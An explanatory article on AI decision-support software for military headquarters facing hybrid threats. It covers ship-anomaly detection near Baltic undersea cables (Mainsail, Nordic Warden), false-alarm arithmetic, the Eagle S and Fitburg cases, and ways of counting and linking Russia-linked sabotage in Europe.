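# AI decision support for military command and force allocation against hybrid threats

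## Hybrid threats, military command and decision-support software

In a military headquarters, an AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and uses artificial intelligence to inform, draft or recommend a decision that a person then makes. The best-known examples come from wars, where staffs use the software mostly to choose targets. European governments now also face sabotage, cyber intrusions and damage to undersea cables in countries that are formally at peace. The officers who deal with such incidents must decide which units to send, which to hold back, and sometimes whether the incident is their responsibility.

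### What makes a threat hybrid

A hybrid threat is a hostile act or campaign, often deniable, that combines means such as sabotage, cyber intrusion and disinformation and stays below the level of open war. There is no agreed definition, and *Hybrid threats searching for a definition*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, collects several that differ even within the EU and NATO. The EU's version covers diplomatic, military, economic and technological methods that states or non-state actors coordinate below the threshold of formally declared war. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* has a broader list that includes irregular armed groups and even regular forces. *Hybrid threats as a concept*, from Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki research centre that works with both organisations, adds that hybrid activity exploits the thresholds of detection and attribution, and the boundaries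 between war and peace and between internal and external security. This is the part that matters most to a headquarters. Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an act, and with what confidence.

These definitions depend on intent and coordination. An officer on watch knows only that a cable has gone dead or a power line has tripped, not whether someone intended it or coordinated it with other events, so calling it "hybrid" at that point is a hypothesis.

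The attacks on the German power grid in September 2026 are an example of sabotage on land. On 1 September saboteurs struck a substation near the Jänschwalde power plant in Brandenburg, and hours later a short circuit knocked out lines at a substation near Cologne. Security officials in both states said they could not rule out foreign powers, according to the Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Germany had already blamed Russia in August after an explosive-laden drone was found at a strategic airport, according to The Brussels Times' *New series of suspected sabotage acts carried out against German critical infrastructure* (2026), and two more drone incidents had followed. But within days of the grid attacks the authorities suspected "climate extremism", and on 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man carrying explosives.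 The federal prosecutor took over the case two days later without alleging any foreign direction, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026).

In November 2025, saboteurs blew up a railway line in Poland. Ciobanu (2025) reported in *Ukrainians working for Russia suspected in railway blast, Poland says* that the suspects were two Ukrainian citizens working for Russia. On the first morning, a headquarters would have had trouble telling this case from the previous one.

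A cyber intrusion leaves little visible evidence. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia attacked the computer systems of Ukrainian state institutions and critical infrastructure. Hybrid CoE counts these attacks as part of a campaign that also included disinformation and diplomatic coercion. Intruders can work through hijacked computers in third countries, and the victim's own technicians or a civilian cyber agency usually find them. An infantry company can do nothing about the intrusion itself, but it may still have to guard the power station that the intrusion has shut down.

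The cargo ship *Fitburg* damaged two telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia at the end of 2025, on its way from Russia to Israel. A ship may drag its anchor over a cable through sabotage or carelessness. In November 2026 a Helsinki court found that the captain and the boatswain had acted deliberately, noting that the anchor had dragged along the seabed for about 130 kilometres, and sent both to prison, according to Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026). The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member* (2026) reports that both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction. Neither outlet mentions a finding that a state gave the order. The investigation and trial took ten months, but a commander who has to send a patrol vessel has perhaps an hour to act.

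A missile strike on an airbase is simpler in these respects. Radar operators can often trace the missile, the armed forces lead the response, and commanders have plans for it. In the hybrid cases above, police, prosecutors and coast guards carried out most of the response.

Incidents also come in clusters. The two German substations lie on opposite sides of the country, and *Explosives found at two more electricity substations in Germany* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that explosives had turned up near two more by 5 September. Bomb disposal teams, helicopters and patrol vessels are few, and a unit guarding one site cannot search another. Force allocation means deciding which units go to which task and which the commander holds in reserve for later incidents. An adversary can stage a minor incident first to stretch the defenders, so routinely sending every unit to the first alarm is unwise.

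### From the first report to the orders

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the Danish defence ministry and parliament, uses the term to cover how commanders plan, decide, carry out decisions and monitor the results. Titles and details differ between countries, but a headquarters handling an incident generally works through five steps.

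1. A report comes in. A cable operator loses a signal, a coast guard radar operator sees a ship slow down, or a police patrol finds a device. The watch officer logs the time, place and source and alerts the duty staff.
2. The staff assess it. Intelligence officers compare the report with what they already hold and judge what probably happened, who may be behind it and how sure they are. Operations officers enter it on the common operating picture, a shared and continuously updated display of forces, incidents and threats, and check which units are near and what those units are already doing.
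3. The operations staff draft options. Each option, or course of action, is a possible plan with its forces, timing and risks. The legal adviser rules out what the force has no power to do and checks the rest against the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may use force. Liaison officers from the police and coast guard explain what their own services can do and what help they want.
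4. Somebody decides. In a military operation this is the commander. In a police operation a police officer is in charge, and the military commander decides only what to lend, often after a ministry has approved the request.
5. The staff turn the decision into orders that give each unit a task, a time and limits. The units report back, and their reports start the round again.

The *Fitburg* case roughly followed this course, and the military played a minor part. A Finnish border guard patrol ship and helicopter found the *Fitburg* and told the crew to halt, raise the anchor and sail into Finnish waters, according to *Finnish police arrest 2 over undersea cable damage* (Oelofse, 2026). The lead then passed from the Gulf of Finland Coast Guard to the Helsinki police, as The Record reported, and prosecutors became involved. The Finnish Defence Forces contributed helicopters to what *Finnish police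 detain cargo vessel Fitburg following subsea cable damage* (Wojciechowski, 2026) describes as a police-led operation. A planning tool that listed only naval units would have left out most of the key participants, including the border guard and the police.

An alliance headquarters has a narrower job. Under NATO policy, the targeted country has primary responsibility for responding, and the Council of the EU's *Hybrid threats* likewise assigns it to the member states. NATO has an intelligence branch for hybrid analysis and, since 2018, has been able to send support teams to members that ask for them. Its members have stated since 2016 that hybrid actions could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause. Invoking it would be a political decision by consensus. The ambiguity of hybrid attacks makes quick consensus far harder, according to an article published by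 NATO (2021).

Still, a NATO commander has forces to allocate. The alliance has reinforced the Baltic with frigates, aircraft and naval drones (MarineLink, *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *NATO allies need a plan for addressing threats* argues that NATO should take a more active role in coordinating national responses.

### Six functions of a decision-support system

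Much of the work in those five steps is collecting, comparing and retyping information. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a July brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines an AI decision-support system as one that performs six functions.

| Function | What the software does | Imagined example: a damaged cable |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor data, reports, documents and outside feeds and links them in one continuously updated knowledge base | Ship positions, the operator's fault report and the patrol roster sit in one place |
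| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's role | The watch officer gets a list of ships that crossed the fault, and the nearest patrol vessels |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An analyst sets up a display for one stretch of seabed |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | The software formats the tasking message and sends it after an officer approves |
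| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, filtered by what they may see | Police see the ship's track but not the secret sensor that recorded it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | The order reaches the coast guard's dispatch system without retyping |

Most of the brief's examples concern artillery, air defence and supply. The example closest to hybrid threats is a senior commander whose system highlights unusual behaviour by an adversary, assesses the risk and suggests ways to deter it.

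Under a strict definition that requires all six functions, a program that only flags odd ship movements near cables, as tools like Mainsail and Nordic Warden do, would count only as a component. The looser definition at the head of this section includes such programs, which is more useful here because their flags can start the whole sequence. Trabucco and Larsen's definition is similarly loose about functions but refers to decisions "in war", a phrase that has to be removed to cover hybrid threats.

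Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also examined the obstacles to two possible uses, resupplying ammunition and planning air missions. They write that the systems they describe are proposals and do not exist. In both cases the main obstacle was getting access to data, more than writing the software, because individual units keep much of the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets. Access would probably be harder in a hybrid incident, because the relevant records belong to police forces, ports, telecommunications companies and grid operators, and a general cannot order any of them to hand the records over. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Denmark examine whether its defence law needs amending to give such systems access to civilian data.

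### Four kinds of software

The term "AI" covers programs that have little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military system often fails to apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Four kinds of system matter for hybrid incidents.

Rule-based software applies rules that a person wrote, such as issuing an alert whenever a ship slows down above a cable. Militaries have had decision aids of this general sort since the 1970s. Their alerts are easy to explain, but the software misses whatever the person who wrote the rules did not foresee.

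Statistical detection uses a model trained on past data to pick out objects or unusual patterns. It can detect things that are too numerous or too subtle to write down as rules. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake.

Optimisation software searches the possible assignments of units to tasks for the one that scores best against a stated goal, within limits such as fuel and distance, and proposes the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco liken the allocation of aircraft to the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do for parcels. The comparison is fair for the arithmetic, but a parcel company knows its destinations, while a headquarters in a hybrid campaign does not know where the next incident will be.

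Language models produce text, so they can summarize reports and draft courses of action and orders. Wood and colleagues write that vendors advertise them for briefings and reports. A draft may contain false statements, which are harder to spot when the writing is fluent.

Commercial products combine these kinds of software. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, uses trained models to detect and track objects. According to Palantir, it also notifies users when conditions they have set are met and lets them ask questions in plain English. The fix for a bad alert depends on which part of the product produced it, and may involve rewriting a rule, retraining a model or correcting a summary.

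### Warning, recommending, transmitting and firing

Military software can have four different roles. Public discussion of military AI tends to focus on weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, which blurs the differences between these roles. Trabucco and Larsen find this focus understandable, given the stakes.

A warning alerts staff to a possible incident. If it is wrong, they spend time on an innocent ship. A force recommendation proposes which units to send, and a bad one may leave a patrol vessel in the wrong bay when the real incident starts. Transmission turns an approved decision into messages and delivers them. An error there can move a unit on an order nobody meant to give. Control of a weapon means the software itself aims or fires. During the Iraq War in 2003, the software in an American Patriot air defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a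 missile, and the Patriot battery shot it down, killing the crew.

The roles are easy to confuse because one platform may perform several of them. The US Army's Maven Smart System, a version of which NATO also uses, can recommend which unit is best able to engage a target and, once a human approves, transmit the fire order to the artillery. Soldiers still fire the gun. In a cable incident, software might similarly recommend sending a helicopter to photograph an anchor chain and transmit the order after a human approves.

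Decision support covers warning, recommendation and transmission. Wood and colleagues place it mainly in the first three stages of the observe, orient, decide and act cycle, a well-known model of military decision-making. In these stages, the software parses intelligence, assembles a picture of the situation, and generates and ranks options. Transmission extends into the fourth stage, acting. The commander still chooses among the options, and the first difficulty is usually deciding whether to believe the warning.

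## Detecting suspicious ships near undersea cables and pipelines

Warnings at sea mostly start from data that ships send out themselves. Most large merchant ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course. In a September video from NATO (2025), the NATO scientist Leonardo Millefiori says that more than 100,000 vessels sail each day and that it is nearly impossible for a human operator to track them all. Any of them could drag an anchor over a cable, and detection software is meant to narrow them down to a list that a watch officer can read.

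### From ship positions to an alert

AIS is useful only while the crew leaves the transmitter on and feeds it true data, so analysts combine it with other sources. Coastal radar detects any large ship within range, even if it is not broadcasting, but does not identify it. Satellites cover the open sea, but only when they pass overhead, and their ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) pick up engine noise and sometimes the sound of an anchor. The software tries to match each radar echo, image or sound to an AIS track. A large echo with no matching track may be a ship that has switched its transmitter off.

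The software also needs a model of normal traffic, which militaries call a pattern of life. The model summarizes statistics from past tracks, such as how fast tankers usually go in a certain lane, where ferries turn and where ships wait for a pilot. The software then scores each new track by how far it departs from the pattern. If tankers in one lane average 12 knots with a standard deviation of 1.5 knots, a tanker doing 7 knots is more than three standard deviations below the average, which is rare enough to raise its score. Loitering, an unexplained change of course or a gap in the AIS signal can raise the score further, and all of these matter more above a cable than ten miles away from one.

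A watch list adds what analysts know about a ship, such as its owner or record, before it does anything odd. But watch lists have gaps. The tanker *Eagle S*, which cut a power cable in December 2024, was not on the EU's sanctions list at the time. Many people already believed it belonged to the shadow fleet, the ships of obscure ownership that Russia uses to evade sanctions.

When a ship's score passes a chosen threshold, the software alerts the watch officer, and a patrol ship, aircraft or drone has to go and look. A lower threshold catches more saboteurs but wastes more of the staff's time on false alarms.

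### Mainsail and Nordic Warden

NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, develops Mainsail, the alliance's tool for detecting suspicious ships near undersea cables and pipelines. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025), it combines satellite imagery, sonar and underwater sensors, and analysts use machine learning on this data to work out patterns of life. NATO first showed Mainsail at an event in October 2024. Staff at a NATO centre for undersea infrastructure in Northwood, near London, use it. According to Seawaves, that centre dates from May 2024 and is a place for sharing information that also supports decisions on deploying forces.

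NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*, which covers the centre's work in 2025, calls Mainsail an "operational prototype" that the Northwood staff use every day. The developers are still fixing bugs and adding features that users ask for, such as replaying a ship's track and handling urgent messages. The tool shows ships and seabed infrastructure on an interactive map, with charts that summarise the traffic. NATO's descriptions do not list the areas that the staff watch.

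The developers have also tried to add sound detection to the system. NATO CMRE's *Anchor Alert* describes a trial off the Danish island of Bornholm in which fixed seabed sensors picked up the sound of a weight hitting the bottom. Mainsail combined that sound with ship tracks and raised an alert automatically. The "suspicious" ship was NATO's research vessel *Alliance*. Willett's *NATO Task Force X Baltic takes new steps in countering CUI risks* reports that it sailed unlike the normal traffic and then dropped iron ballast in place of an anchor. The scientists therefore knew what to listen for and roughly when. They planned to study the sound of a dragging anchor next, which matters most because it can last for hours. Automatically launching an unmanned vessel in response to an alert was also still an idea for the future. In a separate result from 2025, an AI program used the noise picked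 up by a single hydrophone to estimate the distance to several ships at once.

Nordic Warden is the British-led counterpart. It belongs to the Joint Expeditionary Force, ten northern European countries that can act together without waiting for all of NATO. The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* announced it in January 2025, days after the *Eagle S* incident, although British officers had already tested it in the summer of 2024. The software uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk from each ship that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea, the Kattegat and the Baltic. Operators have entered known shadow-fleet ships in advance. When the risk looks high, the system tracks the ship in real time and warns the member countries and NATO. Forces News also uses the name for the response by warships,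 aircraft and troops, which the headquarters at Northwood coordinates. The detailed description dates from the launch, so the areas may have changed by late 2026.

These public accounts give no detection or false alarm rate for either system. This secrecy may be sensible, since knowing the detection threshold could help a saboteur. But without these rates, an outsider can't tell how well a system that "uses AI to identify suspicious ships" works.

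### Why most alerts are false

Because sabotage is rare, even a very good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 20,000 ships pass through an area and one of them is hostile. If the software flags 95% of hostile ships and 1% of harmless ones, it will wrongly flag about 200 ships. The expected number of correct alerts is 0.95, so the chance that a given alert is right is 0.95 divided by 200.95, or about 0.5%.

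If engineers cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of its original level, there are still about 20 false alarms for every real one, and only about 4.5% of alerts are correct. Raising the detection rate hardly helps. At the original false alarm rate, even a detection rate of 100% would make only about 0.5% of alerts correct.

The alert raises the probability that a given ship is hostile from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 210, which justifies pointing a camera at the ship but not seizing it. If the 20,000 transits took a month, the watch would get nearly seven false alarms a day, and sending a patrol vessel after each one would leave none for the hostile ship.

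A second check can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it confirms 90% of the hostile ships that the software flagged and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

| False alarm rate of the software | False alarms in 20,000 transits | Chance that an alert is right | Chance after the second check confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 200 | about 0.5% | about 8% |
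| 0.1% | about 20 | about 4.5% | about 46% |

Requiring both checks misses more hostile ships, because the two together catch about 86% of them. The calculation depends mainly on the checks being independent. A second program that reads the same AIS track will tend to make the same mistake, and most of the improvement disappears. A radar echo, a fault report from the cable's owner or a photograph of the bow provides evidence that doesn't depend on that track. Checks that need few resources can come first, before a commander commits a ship or a helicopter that another incident may need.

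The definition of "hostile" is somewhat flexible. A dragging anchor can break a cable whether or not the captain means it to, so the authorities want to hear about every one. If five ships in the 20,000 were dragging an anchor, about 2.3% of the alarms from the software with the 1% false alarm rate would be correct. Watching for dragging is therefore somewhat easier than watching for sabotage, and it is closer to what the sensors can measure.

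### Drones as a cheaper second look

Inspecting 200 innocent ships with crewed warships is expensive, so NATO's Task Force X Baltic is testing drones instead. For three weeks in June 2025, the alliance ran more than 70 systems in the air, on the surface and underwater, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X-Baltic*. They patrolled, watched narrow passages and cables, and tracked hundreds of vessels a day, including shadow-fleet ships. Availability averaged 75% for eight hours a day, and the uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage by crewed frigates.

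These numbers are encouraging for a first attempt, but they come from the command that ran the trial, which does not show how it worked out the cost. Eight hours a day also leaves sixteen without drone coverage, and the *Fitburg* caused the first reported fault shortly before five in the morning. The saving applies only to surveillance, because a frigate can put a boarding party on a suspicious ship, while a small surveillance drone can only film it. The command does not report how often the drones correctly picked out a ship behaving suspiciously, which the calculation above requires.

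Most of the follow-up has been procurement. In February 2026 eight countries around the Baltic signed a letter of intent to replace the experimental fleet with drones that they own and NATO can task. Britain and the United States have given contracts to companies from the trial, and Germany has bought uncrewed vessels for reconnaissance and demining. Denmark has continued to experiment. The command gives no newer figures on availability or cost.

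### Spoofing, silence and bad seamanship

A crew that wants to hide can broadcast a false position (spoofing). If the false track looks like an ordinary voyage, the score stays low, and only radar or a satellite image will contradict it. Clumsy spoofing is easier to notice but still hard to interpret. In *Russian tugs sail suspiciously over underwater infrastructure*, Staalesen (2026) reports that the Russian tug *Ajax* sailed along Norway's Arctic coast on 16 November 2026 with heavily distorted AIS signals, and attributes the distortion to manipulated GPS. This does not establish who manipulated it, because a jammer on land can distort the position of every ship in the area, including fishing boats.

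A gap in a ship's signal is also ambiguous. A crew may switch off its transmitter before doing something illegal, but signals also drop out when equipment fails or too many ships in a busy strait transmit at once. Raising an alert for every gap increases the false alarm rate, but if the software ignores short gaps, a saboteur can use one to cut a cable, which does not take long.

Some ships behave oddly in plain view, and nobody can explain why even weeks later. In late September the *Ajax* and another tug, the *Sarmat*, circled near the power and data cables of the Danish island of Læsø, and the municipality stayed on high alert for five days. The *Sarmat*, which was towing a barge with an excavator that could work on the seabed, later entered and left the area of the Langeled gas pipeline off Norway three times in less than 24 hours. In November two more Russian tugs drifted off western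 Norway for about three days. Staalesen reports no damage in any of these cases. A detector ought to flag all four tugs, but to measure its accuracy, someone would have to decide whether those alerts were false. The tugs might have been doing reconnaissance, testing how the Danes and Norwegians would react, or having trouble on the voyage because of their age (the *Ajax* is 51 years old).

Ordinary bad seamanship is the hardest thing to distinguish from sabotage, because an anchor that slips by accident slows a ship as much as one the crew lowers on purpose. The officers of the *Eagle S* blamed their loss of speed on engine trouble and the weather, which both often slow ships. A tighter threshold would not have separated these explanations from sabotage, since all of them produce the same track.

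The Helsinki court found that the *Fitburg*'s anchor went down after the ship left St Petersburg and before it left Russian waters, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). So the ship was probably already dragging its anchor when it reached the waters that Finland and Estonia watch. Software that looks for a sudden drop in speed would not have found one there. It would have had to compare the *Fitburg*'s speed with the normal speed of such a ship, allowing for its load and the weather.

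Engineers also cannot simply train a program on past sabotage, because there have been few cases. In a February video from NATO (2025), CMRE director Eric Pouliquen points out that the methods differ, with explosives used on the Nord Stream gas pipelines and a dragged anchor elsewhere. A model of normal traffic avoids this problem because it needs no examples of attacks, but it flags everything unusual, and most unusual things at sea are harmless.

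### The *Eagle S*, hour by hour

The case of the *Eagle S*, the best documented, shows how much an alert can achieve, and when. On 25 December 2024 the Cook Islands-flagged tanker was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga through the Gulf of Finland when its anchor fell to the seabed, cutting or damaging five cables in about six hours. Most of the times below come from the prosecutors' charge, as set out in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025). The court dismissed the case because Finnish criminal law did not apply, and The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* reports on the appeal.

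| Time | What happened | What people ashore could know |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 am | The tanker leaves Ust-Luga | An ordinary departure |
| Before 12.26 pm | The anchor falls and the ship loses speed | AIS shows a slow tanker, with no cause |
| 12.26 pm | EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, fails | The operator sees the fault at once, and AIS shows which ships are near |
| 3.20 pm | The Finnish authorities ask about the anchors. Two officers reply that both are up and secured | The authorities suspect this ship, and its crew denies the problem |
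| 6.04 to 6.44 pm | The anchor damages four telecommunications cables | Faults appear one after another along the ship's course |
| About 6.50 pm | The crew raises the chain on Finnish orders, and the anchor comes off | The authorities now know about the anchor |
| Early next morning | Police and border guards board from helicopters | They control the ship |

The departure time comes from The Insider, which also reports that tracking data showed the tanker slowing sharply and circling near the break. Janes describes the tanker slowing and lingering over EstLink 2. Anomaly detection is designed to find this behaviour. By then, Mainsail existed as a prototype and Nordic Warden had been through its first trial, but the British activated Nordic Warden only in response to the break.

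An earlier alert could have saved EstLink 2 only if it came after the anchor fell and before the ship reached the cable. The prosecutors put the whole drag at about 90 kilometres, and it lasted at least six hours and 24 minutes, so the tanker averaged no more than about 14 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would cover ten kilometres in about 43 minutes. An alert could have worked in that time, but could not be counted on, because the software would have had to detect the slowdown, an officer to judge the tanker more suspicious than the day's other slow ships, and the crew to go forward and check the anchor.

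The four telecommunications cables are a different case, because the first of them failed more than five and a half hours after EstLink 2. By 12.30 pm there were two independent signs, an unusually slow ship and a failed cable underneath it, which together are far stronger evidence than either alone. The call about the anchors came almost three hours after the fault. A program that compared fault reports with ship tracks could have identified a suspect within minutes, as long as the cable's owner shared its data. This seems to me the most convincing use of software in the episode, and it needs hardly any AI.

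But the call failed. One of the two officers later told the court that he had answered in good faith, since nobody had lowered the anchor during the voyage. Whether he was lying or mistaken, the authorities had no independent check, because they had relied on the crew to inspect their own ship. After the call, the tanker sailed on for another two hours and 44 minutes before damaging the next cable. A helicopter crew over the bow could have seen the chain in daylight at 12.45 pm, but by 3.20 pm the sun was setting. An earlier alert would have been most useful if the authorities had used it to send somebody to look before dark.

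Intervening late was still better than not intervening. Baltic Sentinel's *Swift Action by Finnish Authorities Prevented Cable-Sabotaging Tanker from Damaging Balticconnector Pipeline* credits the Finns with saving that gas pipeline and a second power cable, EstLink 1. The prosecutors also thought further damage would have been very likely without the intervention. They never alleged that the officers had dropped the anchor to damage the cables, and Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) attributes the loss of the anchor to a failure of the gear that secured it. An alert would therefore have been correct to call the ship "suspicious", but perhaps not "hostile".

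### Whether patrols and software have reduced the damage

NATO launched Baltic Sentry after the cable breaks of December 2024, in the same month that Nordic Warden began. ASDNews' *NATO Expands its Engagement on Critical Undersea Infrastructure* (2025) describes it as an operation to strengthen NATO's military presence in the Baltic and help members respond. The following months were mostly quiet, but that alone does not show that the patrols and the software worked.

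The counts are too small to support that, and they show no fall in the annual rate. From 2022 to 2024, ships damaged, or probably damaged, a cable or pipeline in the Baltic four times: a tanker off Bornholm in February 2022, the *Newnew Polar Bear* in October 2023, the *Yi Peng 3* in November 2024 and the *Eagle S*. There were two more incidents in 2025. A cable between Sweden and Latvia broke on 26 January, when both new operations were already running, and investigators later judged it an accident. The second incident involved the *Fitburg* on 31 December.

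Breaks appear to have declined because the comparison starts from a cluster. Three of them happened within ten weeks around the turn of 2025, and almost any period after that would look calm. All six episodes also fell between October and February, when the weather is worst, so a quiet summer is weak evidence of a decline. The year 2026 may turn out better. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea* (2026), a November report on the *Fitburg* verdict, mentions no newer break. If there was none, the rate since January 2025 is about one a year, compared with one and a third a year before, and chance could easily produce that difference.

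Even a clear fall in incidents would not show that AI caused it, because other things changed too. Frigates, aircraft and drones arrived at the same time as the software. Six countries around the Baltic and North Sea started asking suspected shadow-fleet ships for proof of insurance, and some captains have gone on trial, which may have deterred others. RAND's June commentary *Deterring Russia Beneath the Waves* (2026) describes the threat to undersea infrastructure as rapidly escalating, so the severity of the threat may have changed as well.

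The patrols may have shortened the response. The *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for three and a half hours after the authorities first asked about it, and the *Fitburg* for about two hours after first contact. But two cases are too few for a firm comparison, and the *Fitburg* still dragged its anchor across nine cables and a gas pipeline in one of the most closely watched seas in Europe. It damaged only two of the cables, which the court attributed to chance, according to Demokraatti.

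## Recognising sabotage on land and cyber incidents

Ship-tracking software can compare each ship with thousands of others that broadcast their positions. Saboteurs on land don't broadcast theirs, and no government could track everyone without mass surveillance. The first sign of sabotage on land is therefore usually the damage, such as a burning warehouse. A cyber intrusion may also go unnoticed until a server fails. The staff then have to work out whether the event was an accident, an ordinary crime or part of a campaign.

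### Why sabotage on land is hard to model

As at sea, there are few past cases to train a model on. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, recorded 14 arson attacks and 11 explosives incidents linked to Russian intelligence in all of Europe in the 12 months to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Ordinary fires are far more common, so most alerts would again be false.

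The known cases are also unrepresentative. The IISS recorded 29 Russia-linked incidents in Poland, 16 of which ended in arrests, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Police usually learn far more about a case once they have a suspect, so a model trained on detailed case files would mostly learn to recognise the habits of saboteurs who were caught.

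Even those saboteurs have little in common. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, examines 172 perpetrators. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal affiliation to Russian intelligence, and nearly all did it for money. Around half travelled to the target country for the job and left immediately afterwards. Only 44 had a criminal record, so a check against police files would have missed about three-quarters. This reliance on amateurs is fairly new. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites the risk firm Dragonfly's finding that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024.

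An amateur saboteur who starts a fire with petrol leaves much the same traces as an insurance fraudster. The police hold the evidence that distinguishes them, such as phone messages and payments, and may keep it secret until a trial. In May 2024 a fire destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping complex in Warsaw, which housed about 1,400 shops and service outlets. The Polish authorities did not announce until May 2025 that Russian intelligence had ordered the arson. Until then, a careful analyst would have had to record the fire as unexplained.

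### How many incidents there are

The IISS paper, published in November 2026, is the newest systematic count of Russia-linked operations, including sabotage, reconnaissance and intimidation. Sabotage rose by 16% in a year, although the total number of incidents fell. Arson attacks rose from seven, or 7% of incidents, to 14, or 16%, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. *Meanwhile in Ukraine* warns against comparing these figures with the institute's 2025 study, which used a narrower dataset. That dataset relied on open sources and included both confirmed and suspected cases, according to Texty.org.ua's *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West*.

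Other organisations count different kinds of incident. The Associated Press keeps a database of incidents that Western officials attribute to a Russian campaign, which had 145 entries in December, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also tracks drones and GPS jamming, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (2026). ICCT and its partner GLOBSEC include foiled plots and propaganda posters, but give no formal inclusion rules in their update.

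| Who counts | What they include | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS | Russia-linked operations, including reconnaissance and intimidation | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 90 |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | Attacks, plots and vandalism tied to Russia | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |
| Associated Press | Incidents that Western officials blame on a Russian campaign | February 2022 to December 2025 | 145 |
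| Institute for the Study of War | Drones, airspace violations, jamming, cyberattacks, undersea sabotage and spying | about a year to February 2026 | more than 120 |
| German security authorities | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany | 2025 | 320 |

Dragonfly reports a 62% increase in hybrid attacks, which may be compatible with the 16% increase in sabotage because hybrid attacks are a broader category. Counts also depend heavily on the standard of proof. ICCT records only 15 cases in Germany over four years, because the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators and so cannot attribute most attempts.

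Recent months also look quieter than they were, because many cases become public only after an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its February update, 29 had happened before the new monitoring period, including eight in early 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites an analyst who had found only four cases of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of that year. The IISS also reported a decline at the time, yet its newer and broader dataset lists 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025. Engineers who set a program's alert threshold by the latest counts will tend to underestimate the current threat.

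### Linking separate events

Investigators discover campaigns by finding what separate incidents share. Software can start this search by comparing every pair of incidents on file for method, target, place, date, phone contacts and payments. The rarer a match is among unrelated incidents, the stronger the evidence that the two incidents are connected.

For example, suppose that one pair of fires in 1,000 has a common organiser. If both fires involve petrol in 80% of the connected pairs and 40% of the unrelated ones, finding petrol at both scenes only doubles the odds, to about 1 in 500. Suppose also that payments from the same cryptocurrency wallet turn up in 20% of connected pairs but only 0.01% of unrelated ones. A wallet match multiplies the original odds by 2,000 and raises the probability of a common organiser from 0.1% to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a payment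 record can be stronger evidence of a link than any description of the fire.

Another reason money is a promising clue is that nearly all of these recruits expect to be paid, but it is hard to trace in time. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while legal cooperation across borders is slow.

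The cases that police have solved show that the method of attack can be a poor guide to which incidents are connected. In September 2025 the Serbian authorities arrested 11 people whom investigators linked to green paint on Jewish sites in Paris, skeletons at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin and pig heads outside mosques. A program comparing methods would have found little to connect these incidents, because the link was the people, who had travelled across Europe in varying groups. In Lithuania, two different pairs of men tried to burn the equipment of the same military supplier in September 2024. According to ICCT, they belonged to a network with a Colombian intermediary in Spain, and other Colombians linked to it had carried out sabotage elsewhere in Europe. The Insider reported that in October 2026 Lithuanian police connected arson attacks on Starlink satellite internet stations in three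 EU countries to one group, a case in which the shared target was an obvious clue.

Linking incidents can also produce a campaign that does not exist. The 320 suspected attempts in Germany form 51,040 possible pairs. If an unrelated pair looks alike by chance once in 1,000 comparisons, the software will find about 51 false links. Some of these will merge two real groups into one imaginary organisation. Close dates are also weak evidence of a link. If the 320 attempts fell at random through the year, about 80 days would still have two or more, and about 22 would have three or more. News coverage adds to the problem because copycats reproduce the method, often within days.

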